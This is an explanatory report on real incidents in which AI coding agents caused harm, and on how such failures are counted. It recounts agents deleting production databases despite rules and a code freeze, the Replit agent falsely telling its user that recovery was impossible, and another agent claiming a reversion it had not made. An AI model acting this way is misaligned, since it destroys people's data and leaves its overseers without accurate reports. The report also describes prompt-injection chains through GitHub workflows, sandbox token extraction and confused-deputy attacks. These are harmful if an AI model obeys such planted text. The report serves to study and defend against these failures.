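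PocketOS also had written rules for the agent. Crane considers these a safeguard that failed, and he stresses that he was using an expensive, highly capable model. The rule that the agent later quoted forbade destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history, unless the user asked for them. Its wording did not cover a request to delete a cloud volume, which is not a git command. Most people would see that the rule's purpose applied even more strongly to a database, but no software enforced its wording or its purpose. Crane concludes that a model can disregard instructions in its prompt, so the systems that receive its requests have to enforce the limits.

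### Replit, July 2025

The Replit case is older and less publicly documented. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's agent and posting about it on social media. Fortune reported in July 2025 that the agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody, including the agent, should change the production system. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still run commands that changed production data. Enforcing it would have required removing the agent's write access to the database.

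The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. Fortune's account does not establish why the results were empty. There may have been no data where the agent looked, or it may have queried the wrong place. Either way, an empty result was a reason to stop and check. The agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval, but it went ahead.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He called this "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. With separate databases, the same mistaken command would have destroyed only test data. Replit also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

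Lemkin then asked about recovery, and the agent told him a rollback would not work. This was false, or at least badly misleading, because he recovered the data himself. He suspected the agent either invented the answer or did not know what recovery options it had.

The false statement after the deletion could have done more lasting harm than the deletion itself. If Lemkin had believed it and stopped trying to recover the data, the loss might have become permanent. The missing checkpoint was a way to look up the available backups without asking the agent that had just deleted the database. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

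### A reported deletion and a disputed one

In July 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had wiped a personal project's database within ten minutes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the incident to July 28 and relies on that one user's post. One article in the entry places it in early August. This must be wrong because Antipov (2026) had already described it in Russian on July 30, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

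According to the report, the developer gave the agent direct access to a live database at the hosting company Supabase and let it fix problems on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases, and ran its "migrate diff" command, which compares database structures. The command can erase data, though its name doesn't suggest this. To make the comparison, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties before replaying the project's past migrations. The agent supplied the address of the production database as the shadow.

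Prisma therefore deleted all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated folder of migrations. The site lost its user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma could not rebuild two of the tables because the old migrations did not include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done, unlike the Replit agent, which gave false information about recovery. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

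The technical mechanism is well documented, even though the incident is not. Prisma's *shadow database* page warns users not to enter the same address for the main and shadow databases because this might delete all their data. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such cases are failures of the tools, not of the agents. Madden leads the engineering team for Prisma's open-source software, and his post promotes a new version that has no shadow database, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. But a post on Railway's help forum supports his argument. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes running the same command by hand and wiping the database of a live business.

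Railway told azarapersi in an automated reply that it could not restore data lost through a user's own actions. PocketOS received a more reassuring answer, but the cases differ technically, since azarapersi's command deleted the tables inside a database, while the PocketOS agent deleted a whole volume. Still, the PocketOS case is not a reason to assume that a cloud provider will have a spare copy.

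Another story that spread widely in October 2026 may not have involved an agent. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted a fully edited season of *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) presented this as fact in its headline, but the article said that the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a "technical breakdown". Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), published the same day, treated the claim as disputed.

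TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, argued that her wording, "human factor" and "not AI", did not completely rule out a role for AI. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found no AI involvement. TV4 is not a neutral party, but the only evidence against its account comes from unnamed sources in one newspaper, so the case should not count as an agent failure unless stronger evidence appears. The raw footage survived, and the season, which was due to start on November 22, will air in 2027 after editors recut it.

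### How far single cases can be trusted

These cases prove that an agent can delete a production database through a series of ordinary steps. They don't show how often it happens, because case studies don't report how many times agents had similar access and did no harm. The published cases are also unusual. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April, according to Leib, while a developer who restores a table from last night's backup has little reason to write about it. Reports of agents making good decisions are even harder to find. The agent's advice to keep the two websites apart is on record only because Grigorev ignored it and then lost his database.

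The cases also cannot show that an agent is more dangerous than a person with the same access. Azarapersi, working without an agent, made the same mistake as the Supabase agent. A fair comparison would need people and agents doing the same jobs with the same permissions.

Early errors in reports of an incident can also persist after they have been corrected. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Railway recovered the data, and 30 hours was the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post. By then his customers were working from a three-month-old backup. Chandler, writing a week after the recovery, still describes that backup as the eventual solution, though the same article quotes Railway as saying it had restored the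 data. Chandler also claims that none of Grigorev's new precautions involved changes to the agent, though Grigorev had stopped it from running Terraform commands. A researcher who counted incidents from such summaries would copy these errors into the totals.

The agents' reasons are even harder to establish. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, which he presented as a confession. In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, The Verge advised readers to be cautious because some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

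A language model answers "why did you do that?" like any other prompt, by generating text that fits what came before. If its earlier commands are still in the prompt, it can often list them accurately, but it has no such record of its motive unless it wrote one down at the time. If the user asking is angry, the model is also likely to generate an apology. The PocketOS agent may have guessed that the volume belonged to staging, as it later wrote, or it may have generated the request without considering which system it would affect. Either would have led to the same command and, quite possibly, the same apology.

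The Replit case gives a specific reason to doubt the agent's claim that it panicked. The same agent also claimed that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin disproved that. Nobody could test the claim about panicking, but that is not a good reason to trust it more.

Text that an agent produces before it acts is better evidence of its reasons than an explanation it gives afterward. The DataTalks.Club agent explained its choice of terraform destroy before running the command, so the explanation was part of the input for its next step. The explanation doesn't prove what caused the choice, but the agent could not have written it to account for a disaster that had not happened yet. Complete logs, with every prompt, command and result in order, would let outsiders check such explanations. Crane published the final command and the apology, but not the steps that led from the credential mismatch to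 the deletion.

### Links and missing checkpoints

The table leaves out the Swedish case because nobody has established that an agent took part. The Supabase row relies on the developer's own report, and the account of what the agent assumed about the PocketOS volume relies on the agent's later explanation.

| Case | Link in the chain | Assumption | What was true | Missing checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
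| DataTalks.Club | Grigorev adds a new site to the existing Terraform setup | The saving justifies the added complexity | Commands for the site can now reach the course platform | Separate setups for separate projects |
| DataTalks.Club | Agent applies a plan without the state file | No infrastructure exists yet | The platform is running, and its record is on another computer | A person reads the plan before the apply step |
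| DataTalks.Club | Agent unpacks the old state file over the new one | The archive is safe to unpack | The old file lists all of production | Approval before the agent overwrites the state file |
| DataTalks.Club | Agent runs terraform destroy | The command will remove only duplicates | It will remove the course platform | A person confirms the list of deletions; deletion protection |
| DataTalks.Club | Snapshots disappear with the database | Automatic backups will survive | The deletion request covers them too | A separate backup and a tested restore |
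| PocketOS | Agent tries to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume | Deletion is an acceptable repair | Nobody has asked for a deletion | The agent reports the mismatch and waits |
| PocketOS | Agent finds and uses a stored token | Crane thinks the token is for managing domains | It gives access to the whole account | A token limited to its purpose |
| PocketOS | Agent sends volumeDelete | The volume belongs to staging | It holds the production database | Confirmation by a person, or a delay before deletion |
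| Replit | Agent changes data during a freeze | Lemkin expects the instruction to hold | The agent can still write to production | A technical block on changes; separate databases |
| Replit | Agent rules out a rollback | The data is beyond recovery | Lemkin can recover it | A check of recovery options that does not rely on the agent |
| Supabase | Agent supplies a shadow database for a comparison | The database is disposable | It is the production database | No production password for the agent; a tool that refuses to empty a live database |

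## Planted instructions that travel through release pipelines

The database deletions at DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and Replit were accidents, but an outsider can start a similar chain of failures on purpose by writing an instruction into something an agent will read, such as a bug report, a web page or a source file. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the user's request and everything the agent reads share one prompt. The harness can label outside material as untrusted, and developers train models to ignore instructions in it, but the model still receives all of it as text and sometimes follows the planted instruction.

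A person looking at the same file may see nothing unusual. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), an advisory about two of Amazon's coding agents, mentions commands hidden with invisible characters. It says these attacks need an open chat session and deliberate access to the malicious file. An attack on an agent in a release pipeline may need neither, because a stranger's message can start the agent.

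### How a stranger's text reaches the release job

The code-hosting site GitHub can run automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening an issue (a bug report or request). On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can usually open one. Some projects use an agent in such a workflow to sort and answer issues, so a stranger can start the agent and add text to its prompt without a maintainer being involved.

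Even a job that only sorts issues may share resources with the job that publishes the software. Both may use the same token or the same cache, a store of files that workflows keep between runs to save time. If they share a cache, the release job loads whatever the sorting job left there. The memory of the machine that runs the agent may also contain secrets. An attacker who gets from the agent to the release job through any of these can affect every computer that installs the next update, rather than just one repository.

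Ordinary scripts can also run planted instructions. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises findings by the security company Radware about at least 83 malicious posts to 61 public repositories, most of them made within 43 minutes on September 1. The hidden commands could run only where a workflow pasted the text of a post straight into shell code. Radware found evidence that this happened in two cases, but could not say whether any code changed. An agent with shell access adds to the risk because it can turn a stranger's text into a command even if the workflow never pastes that text into a script.

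### Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

The Amazon Q Developer extension adds a coding assistant to Microsoft's editor VS Code. It had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. In July 2025 Amazon released a version containing a planted instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

The attacker got in through Amazon's build service, CodeBuild, without needing to fool an agent. CodeBuild automatically built pull requests from outsiders, which meant running their code on a machine that held a token for the repository in its memory. AWS (2025) explains that code in a pull request could read that token, and that an attacker had used this technique against two of its repositories, including the one that contained the Amazon Q extension. The token could also write to the repository, a scope that AWS's *Security Update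 for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls inappropriate. The release process then included the attacker's change automatically.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the sequence of events through public GitHub records. On July 13, an account called lkmanka58 added the instruction to the repository and, twenty minutes later, changed the packaging script to include it. The script change applied only to production builds, so tests ran on a clean version. Its description was copied from another account's change. Amazon released version 1.84.0 on July 17. A pull request late on July 18 removed the script change, and version 1.85.0 followed within five hours. Version 1.84.0 had been the newest for about 31 hours.

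Amazon's own checks do not seem to have caught the planted instructions; SC Media reports that AWS was responding to a warning from security researchers. AWS published its advisory on the evening of July 23, four days after the fix and several hours after 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* broke the story.

Accounts differ on why the instruction did not harm Amazon's users. AWS says a syntax error prevented the code from executing. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, says the code did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. The attacker claimed to have made it defective on purpose, as a warning. In all three accounts, the attack failed because of its own flaw rather than because a checkpoint in the pipeline stopped it.

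The start of the chain is also unclear. The attacker told 404 Media that they had obtained administrator credentials through a pull request made in late June from an account with no access. Zenity Labs found no activity by lkmanka58 in the repository that month, though the attacker could have used another account. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury told The Stack that the malicious pull requests were still missing.

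AWS replaced the token, removed the code and withdrew version 1.84.0, but it had to ask users to remove installed copies. It also made the memory of CodeBuild machines harder to read. AWS still advised customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically, because code in a build can reach anything the build machine can. Wiz later found a similar weakness in other AWS repositories that these changes had not fixed. AWS (2026) then audited all its open-source repositories on GitHub, and reported no sign in its logs that anyone else had exploited the weakness Wiz demonstrated.

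### Cline, February 2026

On December 21, 2025, Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, added a workflow in which Claude, acting as an agent, read each new issue and could run shell commands. Any GitHub user could trigger it. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the workflow could read the repository but not change its code. However, it shared a cache with the job that published a nightly test version. An attacker could put instructions in an issue title to make Claude run a program that replaced files in the cache. The nightly job would then load and run those files in the environment that held its publishing tokens.

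The nightly tokens gave the same access as the production ones. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan), the security researcher who found the weakness, explains that the two VS Code extension stores tie a token to a publisher, not to a single extension. On npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for nightly and production versions. Khan tested the first step of the attack on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt.

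Khan reported the problem to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried to reach the company several more times, without success. Between January 31 and February 3, the nightly job failed in ways that suggested someone had already tampered with the cache. Khan published the findings on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that stolen Cline credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied on February 11 that it had revoked every old token.

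Cline's staff had deleted the wrong npm token while replacing the exposed one. They then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. Someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) gives the same time and version. Khan presumes that the publisher had exploited the issue-sorting workflow, but nobody has proved how the token leaked.

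Likhith (2026) reports that monitoring by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline published a clean version nearly eight hours after the bad one. By then npm had recorded about 4,000 downloads, which may include automated ones, so the number of people affected is uncertain. The only change in the bad version was a script that also installed OpenClaw, an autonomous agent. Cline calls OpenClaw legitimate and says it posed no security risk. That description is generous, since the agent was installed without users' knowledge, but the attacker could have sent something much worse. The VS Code extension, which Cline says has passed five million installs, was unaffected because the company had replaced its tokens correctly.

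Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval and that this had reduced the exposure. The requirement made no difference for npm, because the approval gate was in Cline's pipeline and the registry accepted uploads from anyone who had the token. Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agent, stopped using caches in publishing jobs and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with proof of identity tied to each workflow run. Staff who revoke a credential must now test that it no longer works.

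### A similar path at OpenAI, November 2026

Nine months after the Cline release, Worty and Madder (2026), two researchers at the security company Depi, described much the same way to attack OpenAI's Codex package on npm, which developers download millions of times a month. The attack in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* started from a workflow that used Codex to label issues. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and the text of the issue went into the agent's prompt.

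Codex ran inside a sandbox with no publishing secrets in its environment. But the process that managed the job kept tokens in memory on the same machine, as CodeBuild had done, and the researchers found a way to read them from inside the sandbox. The proposed chain then went through the shared cache to a more privileged build job, and then to a release.

Worty and Madder write that the vulnerability gave them control over OpenAI's publishing pipeline. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, is more cautious. Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment, and did not publish a malicious release. It tested the sandbox escape with a setting that let the agent write files, but OpenAI's public configuration was read-only. GitHub had restricted cache writes from untrusted triggers in June 2026, which may have blocked a later step. Depi's work is therefore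 good evidence for the early steps, but weaker evidence that the whole attack would have succeeded against OpenAI.

OpenAI fixed the configuration by replacing the agent with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands. An attacker can still try to trick that model, but the likely result is a wrong label.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program tricked in this way a "confused deputy", a term Norm Hardy introduced in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, with permission to write to a protected folder where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell it where to save debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission on the user's behalf.

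Agents that read public text can easily become confused deputies. Levi's *GitLost* describes a July 2026 attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows. An outsider who could not read an organisation's private repositories posted an issue in a public one, and the agent, which could read both, disclosed private data. Checking the agent's token would not have helped, because the token was genuine and the agent had permission for everything it did. The system needed to check whose request the agent was carrying out. Cline makes the same point about its own workflow, which it says was equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access.

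In the Amazon Q attack, the attacker intended to act through customers' coding assistants at the other end of the pipeline. These assistants often had access to the customers' cloud accounts, which the attacker lacked. Attackers tried the same approach in early 2026 with an editor extension for the security scanner Trivy. Robert reports that the malicious releases carried instructions for agents on users' computers and were available for about 34 hours.

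An attacker with a stolen token does not need to trick an agent into publishing for them. Whoever published Cline 2.3.0 could upload it directly, so by then better protection against prompt injection would not have stopped the release.

### Attack and accident compared

Many of the weaknesses are the same as in the database deletions. The token at AWS had too much scope, as did the one at PocketOS. Misleading displays hampered recovery in both kinds of case. Cline saw no active tokens on npm's page while one still worked, and Grigorev saw no snapshots in the AWS console while one survived. Restricting what an agent can reach helps whether a harmful action stems from an attacker's instruction or a wrong guess. Some detection methods may also cover both. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) defines a cascade attack as the spread of "adversarial or erroneous influence" between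 agents, and its monitor looks for the pattern of spread, whatever the cause.

A low failure rate per run gives less protection when someone is trying to cause the failure. A 1% rate of accidental failure might be tolerable for a job that can do little damage. But if a planted instruction succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who can open 300 issues has a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker can also choose the repository where success is worth most.

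Tests are also weaker against an attacker. The online shop's tests missed the German orders by chance, and fresher sample data would have exposed the error. At Amazon, the planted code was designed to stay out of test builds, so better test data would not have exposed it. Backups are weaker too, because they can restore a deleted table but cannot make a leaked token secret again or remove a bad update from a customer's laptop.

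Defences against attackers can fail to prevent accidents. A workflow that accepts only trusted users would have admitted Grigorev and Crane, and a filter for hostile text would have found nothing in their requests. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures from ordinary use of coding tools. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database without checking the size of the data or the price, and six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400 instead of about $30. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that protection has to go beyond defences against malicious prompts.

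They also cite Amazon Q alongside Replit as a sign that agents struggle to follow instructions. The comparison is poor because no agent misread anything in the events that led to Amazon's release. They write that Amazon "narrowly avoided distributing unsafe code", but according to AWS's advisory, the code did go out to users. Treating the case as an agent's mistake would direct attention to the model, when AWS needed to fix a token and a build service.

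Test sets can have the opposite bias, covering only failures that an attacker triggers. *The Agent Incident Registry* contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered. It compares its records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, and finds that every test involves an attacker. An agent could pass all of these tests and still run `terraform destroy` with the wrong state file.

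## What incident collections and surveys count

A handful of deletions and attacks cannot show what usually goes wrong, so researchers have drawn larger samples from issue trackers, chat histories, public disclosures and surveys. Their results depend heavily on where they looked. In one collection about 60% of the failures did serious harm, while in another fewer than 0.1% did damage that was hard to reverse.

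### Complaints on issue trackers

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 AI models and coding tools. They used a vote among three language models to identify the issues that described a safety failure, which left 789. Human reviewers then removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no operational effect, leaving 547. They rated 176 of these "high" and 150 "critical" on a five-point severity scale. Data loss occurred in 170 cases and a security breach in 101.

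The most common failure, in 221 cases, was breaking an explicit instruction. In one, a developer asked an agent to patch a live service by adding code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. It then falsely claimed to have reverted the change. It also added a library without checking that the hosting platform supported it, which crashed production and forced an emergency rollback. In another case, an agent debugging an authorisation error searched the developer's computer for credentials and exposed them in an outside service's logs. The PocketOS agent had also responded to a credential problem by searching for a token.

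Al Hasan and Biswas rate an incident "critical" when its harm is immediate and irreversible. Their 150 critical cases include the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code and the $2,400 cloud bill, so not all of them are lost databases. Al Hasan and Biswas also report 189 incidents of false claims, forged evidence or unjustified assurances, but that total adds up three categories that can overlap, so the number of separate incidents may be lower.

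An issue tracker cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often agents did the same work without trouble. Over 65% of the failures arose in bug fixing or in setup and configuration. Those tasks are unusually risky if they make up 30% of what agents do, but safer than average if they make up 80%. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this limit but still conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy", which their data cannot show. Their comparison of severity within each type of task is better supported because it does not need a count of successful runs, although it still depends on which failures people report. About two-thirds of the failures in bug fixing and setup were high or critical, compared with fewer than half of those in documentation and optimisation.

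Issue trackers, like published case studies, over-represent severe failures. Suppose agents cause 1,000 minor failures and 10 severe ones, and users report 1% of the minor failures and 80% of the severe ones. The tracker will then show 10 minor failures and 8 severe ones, so severe failures will make up 44% of the reports but only about 1% of all failures.

The choice of trackers also affects the counts. Many of the reports concern Claude Code, which is popular and has a busy issue page, so their number is weak evidence of whether it is less safe than its rivals. Al Hasan and Biswas also excluded six agent frameworks because most of their issues concerned the surrounding software rather than the model. This exclusion probably overstates the models' share of failures. Even so, of the 15 failures they traced to a source, they attributed six to the surrounding software. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering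 Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and likewise found that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system.

### Ordinary coding sessions

Complete records of coding sessions come closer to providing a denominator. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from developers who had made their chat histories public. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass rejected nearly half of the candidates, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

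In 90.5% of the episodes, the agent only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. In 8.4% it caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%), or about one for every 1,900 sessions, involved damage that was hard to reverse. For example, agents finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Five of the 11 affected systems outside the project.

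By comparison, Al Hasan and Biswas rated 27% of the failures they collected critical, about 400 times the share that Tang and colleagues found hard to reverse. The definitions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how each team selected cases. Al Hasan and Biswas collected failures that users thought worth reporting, while Tang and colleagues collected every visible objection, including complaints about an agent that asked too many questions.

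The figure of one in 1,900 is still a poor estimate of the risk in production work. The model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time, so a few wrong labels could change a count of 11 a lot. The sample contains few private projects or internal company systems, where agents may have more access to production. It also omits damage that nobody noticed during the session. For instance, the developer with the $2,400 bill had no reason to object until six months later.

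Supervision may also explain why so little damage was lasting. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3%, and the developer had to push back in 91%. Tang and colleagues warn against treating the low rate of damage as evidence that the agents are inherently safe. Agents that ran in a terminal drew fewer objections per message than those in a code editor, but their damage reached the wider project or an outside system in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for agents in an editor. Developers use the two kinds of agent for different jobs, which may explain the difference.

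The number of these episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken instructions and false reports of success made up a growing share of them, but did not necessarily become more common overall.

### Failures between agents

Cemri and colleagues examined logs of multi-agent systems working on benchmark tasks. Their classification, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model used MAST to label 1,642 runs from seven frameworks.

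Its percentages need careful reading because they have changed between versions. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives shares of 42%, 37% and 21% for the three groups, but describes an analysis of just over 200 runs. *Maat* (2026) leaves out the frequencies of individual types because the figures in the latest revision differ from earlier ones.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in MAST shared a workspace and a central coordinator. Some of MAST's failure types, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. A coding agent, a build server and a database often share no workspace. The benchmark runs also show whether agents completed a task, not what they would have damaged in a live system. MAST is therefore more useful as a list of places to put checks than as a measure of deployment risk.

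### Demonstrated and realised harm

*The Agent Incident Registry* draws on public disclosures, including security advisories, incident databases, research papers and press reports. Merging duplicates reduced 602 candidates to 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. The registry classes harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence, and as demonstrated if a researcher showed that an attack works but nobody was harmed.

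| How the event came to light | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of all the records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm, but this share depends on how many vulnerability reports the compilers happened to find. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, the share is 24%. A single security researcher's website supplied 75 of those 336 records, none with realised harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%.

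The mix of records also affects how harm appears to vary with autonomy. In the group of 336, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents, but most assistant records are vulnerability reports, while more than half of those about fully autonomous agents are attacks or accidents. When the compilers adjusted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosures, the shares ranged from 34% to 45%, with no steady rise. Some of the groups were very small, so this does not prove that autonomy is harmless.

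The registry does not show which safeguards work. For 390 of the 487 records, the compilers found no information about how a safeguard performed, and safeguards that prevent incidents seldom attract publicity. The compilers also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. Cyera, which counted 188 cases, sells data-security software. Both counts warrant caution because a security vendor can count honestly and still have a commercial interest in defining incidents broadly.

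### Failures that nobody reported

Some failures produce no complaint because nobody knows about them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 such failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs. The system had about 40 scheduled jobs and more than 4,000 automated tests. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days while the automated indicators showed nothing wrong. People discovered about 70% of them by noticing something odd in the system's output.

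One chain of failures began when a malformed character in text from the web cut short a request to a language model, producing an error message. A logging function wrote the message to the channel that carried the system's data, so the next step stored it as content. A second model received the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of an invented "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine report. Moving log messages to a separate channel was enough to break the chain.

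The longest failure lasted 60 days, during which the operating system blocked a backup job from writing to an external drive. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. The Replit agent's queries also came back empty. In both cases, an empty result could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the search had failed.

Wu also assessed whether the system's automated audit, as it stood before each of 15 incidents, would have caught that incident. It would have missed 13 and only partly caught the other two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. Knight Capital's managers had the same difficulty when they fixed one deployment problem but remained exposed to the next.

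These results come from one small system. Wu and Claude, which helped to build it, classified the failures without independent reviewers. The collection includes only failures that the automated checks missed, so it cannot show how many others those checks prevented. Most of the 22 failures were ordinary software or operating failures. Only four involved fabricated content, and in one of those a simple fallback script produced it, not a language model.

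Researchers can also look for weaknesses before they cause an incident. In *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026) inspected 433 open-source agent systems that run in containers (software packages that a hosting platform can stop and replace). Of the 265 systems that needed to keep conversations, paused work or memories, 99 (37%) would lose them in a restart. The team then triggered restarts and similar events in 12 systems, and 14 of the 16 failures it had predicted occurred.

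Some of these weaknesses arise even though each component works as documented. The production server for LangGraph, a popular agent framework, allows up to three minutes for work to finish after a stop signal, but Docker, which runs the containers, kills the process after ten seconds by default. An agent that resumes after an interruption may also repeat a step, such as charging a payment or creating a server. Mastouri and colleagues found 87 systems where this could matter, but they could not tell from the files alone whether a repeated action would be harmless. The study measures how common certain weaknesses are among the LangGraph systems it examined, but not how often those weaknesses have caused losses.

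### Release speed and stability

DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software professionals each year about how quickly they release software and how reliable the releases are. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. People who used more AI reported faster delivery, reversing the previous year's result. They also reported more instability, as in the previous year.

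The summary in DORA's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025) states that AI adoption "still increases delivery instability". Another passage, which RedMonk (2025) quotes, uses the more cautious phrase "currently associated with". The cautious wording is better because DORA's model can adjust only for differences that the survey measures. The model compares the expected answers of two people with the same traits, environment and processes but different levels of AI use. A company in a hurry to launch a product might both adopt more AI and tolerate more failed releases. A team with an unstable system might turn to AI to keep up with repairs.

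Even if AI caused the instability, the cause might not be agents. The survey covers AI-assisted development in general, including developers who accept suggestions from a chatbot and release the code by hand. It does not separate out teams that let agents deploy software or change infrastructure.

DORA's explanation is that more changes lead to instability when a team lacks strong tests, version control and fast feedback (Google Cloud, 2025). DORA also reports that loosely coupled teams gain from AI while tightly coupled ones see little or no benefit. This agrees with Perrow's theory of accidents, although a survey cannot establish the mechanism. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report has a similar message, that AI magnifies the problems of organisations with weak engineering practices. Some companies do face pressure from the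 volume of changes. When AI helped Spotify more than double its monthly code changes, the company reviewed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, as InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes.

Pipeline records avoid the problem of self-reporting. CircleCI, which sells pipeline software, analysed more than 28 million workflows for its 2026 report. Powell and Schmitt (2026), in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, report an average 59% rise in throughput, almost all of it from the top teams. In October, CircleCI's newsletter reported that success rates on the main branch, the shared version of the code, had recovered from a five-year low (Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*). Some of the trouble that DORA found in 2025 may therefore have eased. But a failed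 workflow can mean that a test caught an error in time, and a successful one can still release a bad change, as the online shop's currency migration would have done.

How long agents run without help also affects what these records can show. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers 86 systems in production or pilot use, surveyed between July and October 2025. About two-thirds ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Short runs give errors less chance to accumulate, so failure rates from these closely supervised systems would be a poor guide to how often an agent fails when it makes hundreds of tool calls in one turn. The survey recruited people through agent events, an online course and professional networks, so it may not represent companies in general. It also predates the large increase in the length of tasks that agents can complete.

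### Findings that do not need a failure rate

Well-documented examples are enough to show that agents can cause serious harm without an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* has 34 records in which a generative AI agent acted, no attacker was involved and a real party suffered harm. By the registry's rules, at least 34 such incidents have become public, and this would be true even if agents had completed billions of other tasks safely.

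There is also good evidence that written instructions do not reliably restrain agents. Broken instructions were the largest category in both user collections, at 40% of the failures on issue trackers and 38% of the episodes in coding sessions. The close match could be a coincidence, since both collections depend on complaints and people readily notice when an agent ignores a direct order. But even without a precise rate, hundreds of examples are enough to show that an agent might disregard an instruction a team relies on, such as "do not touch production".

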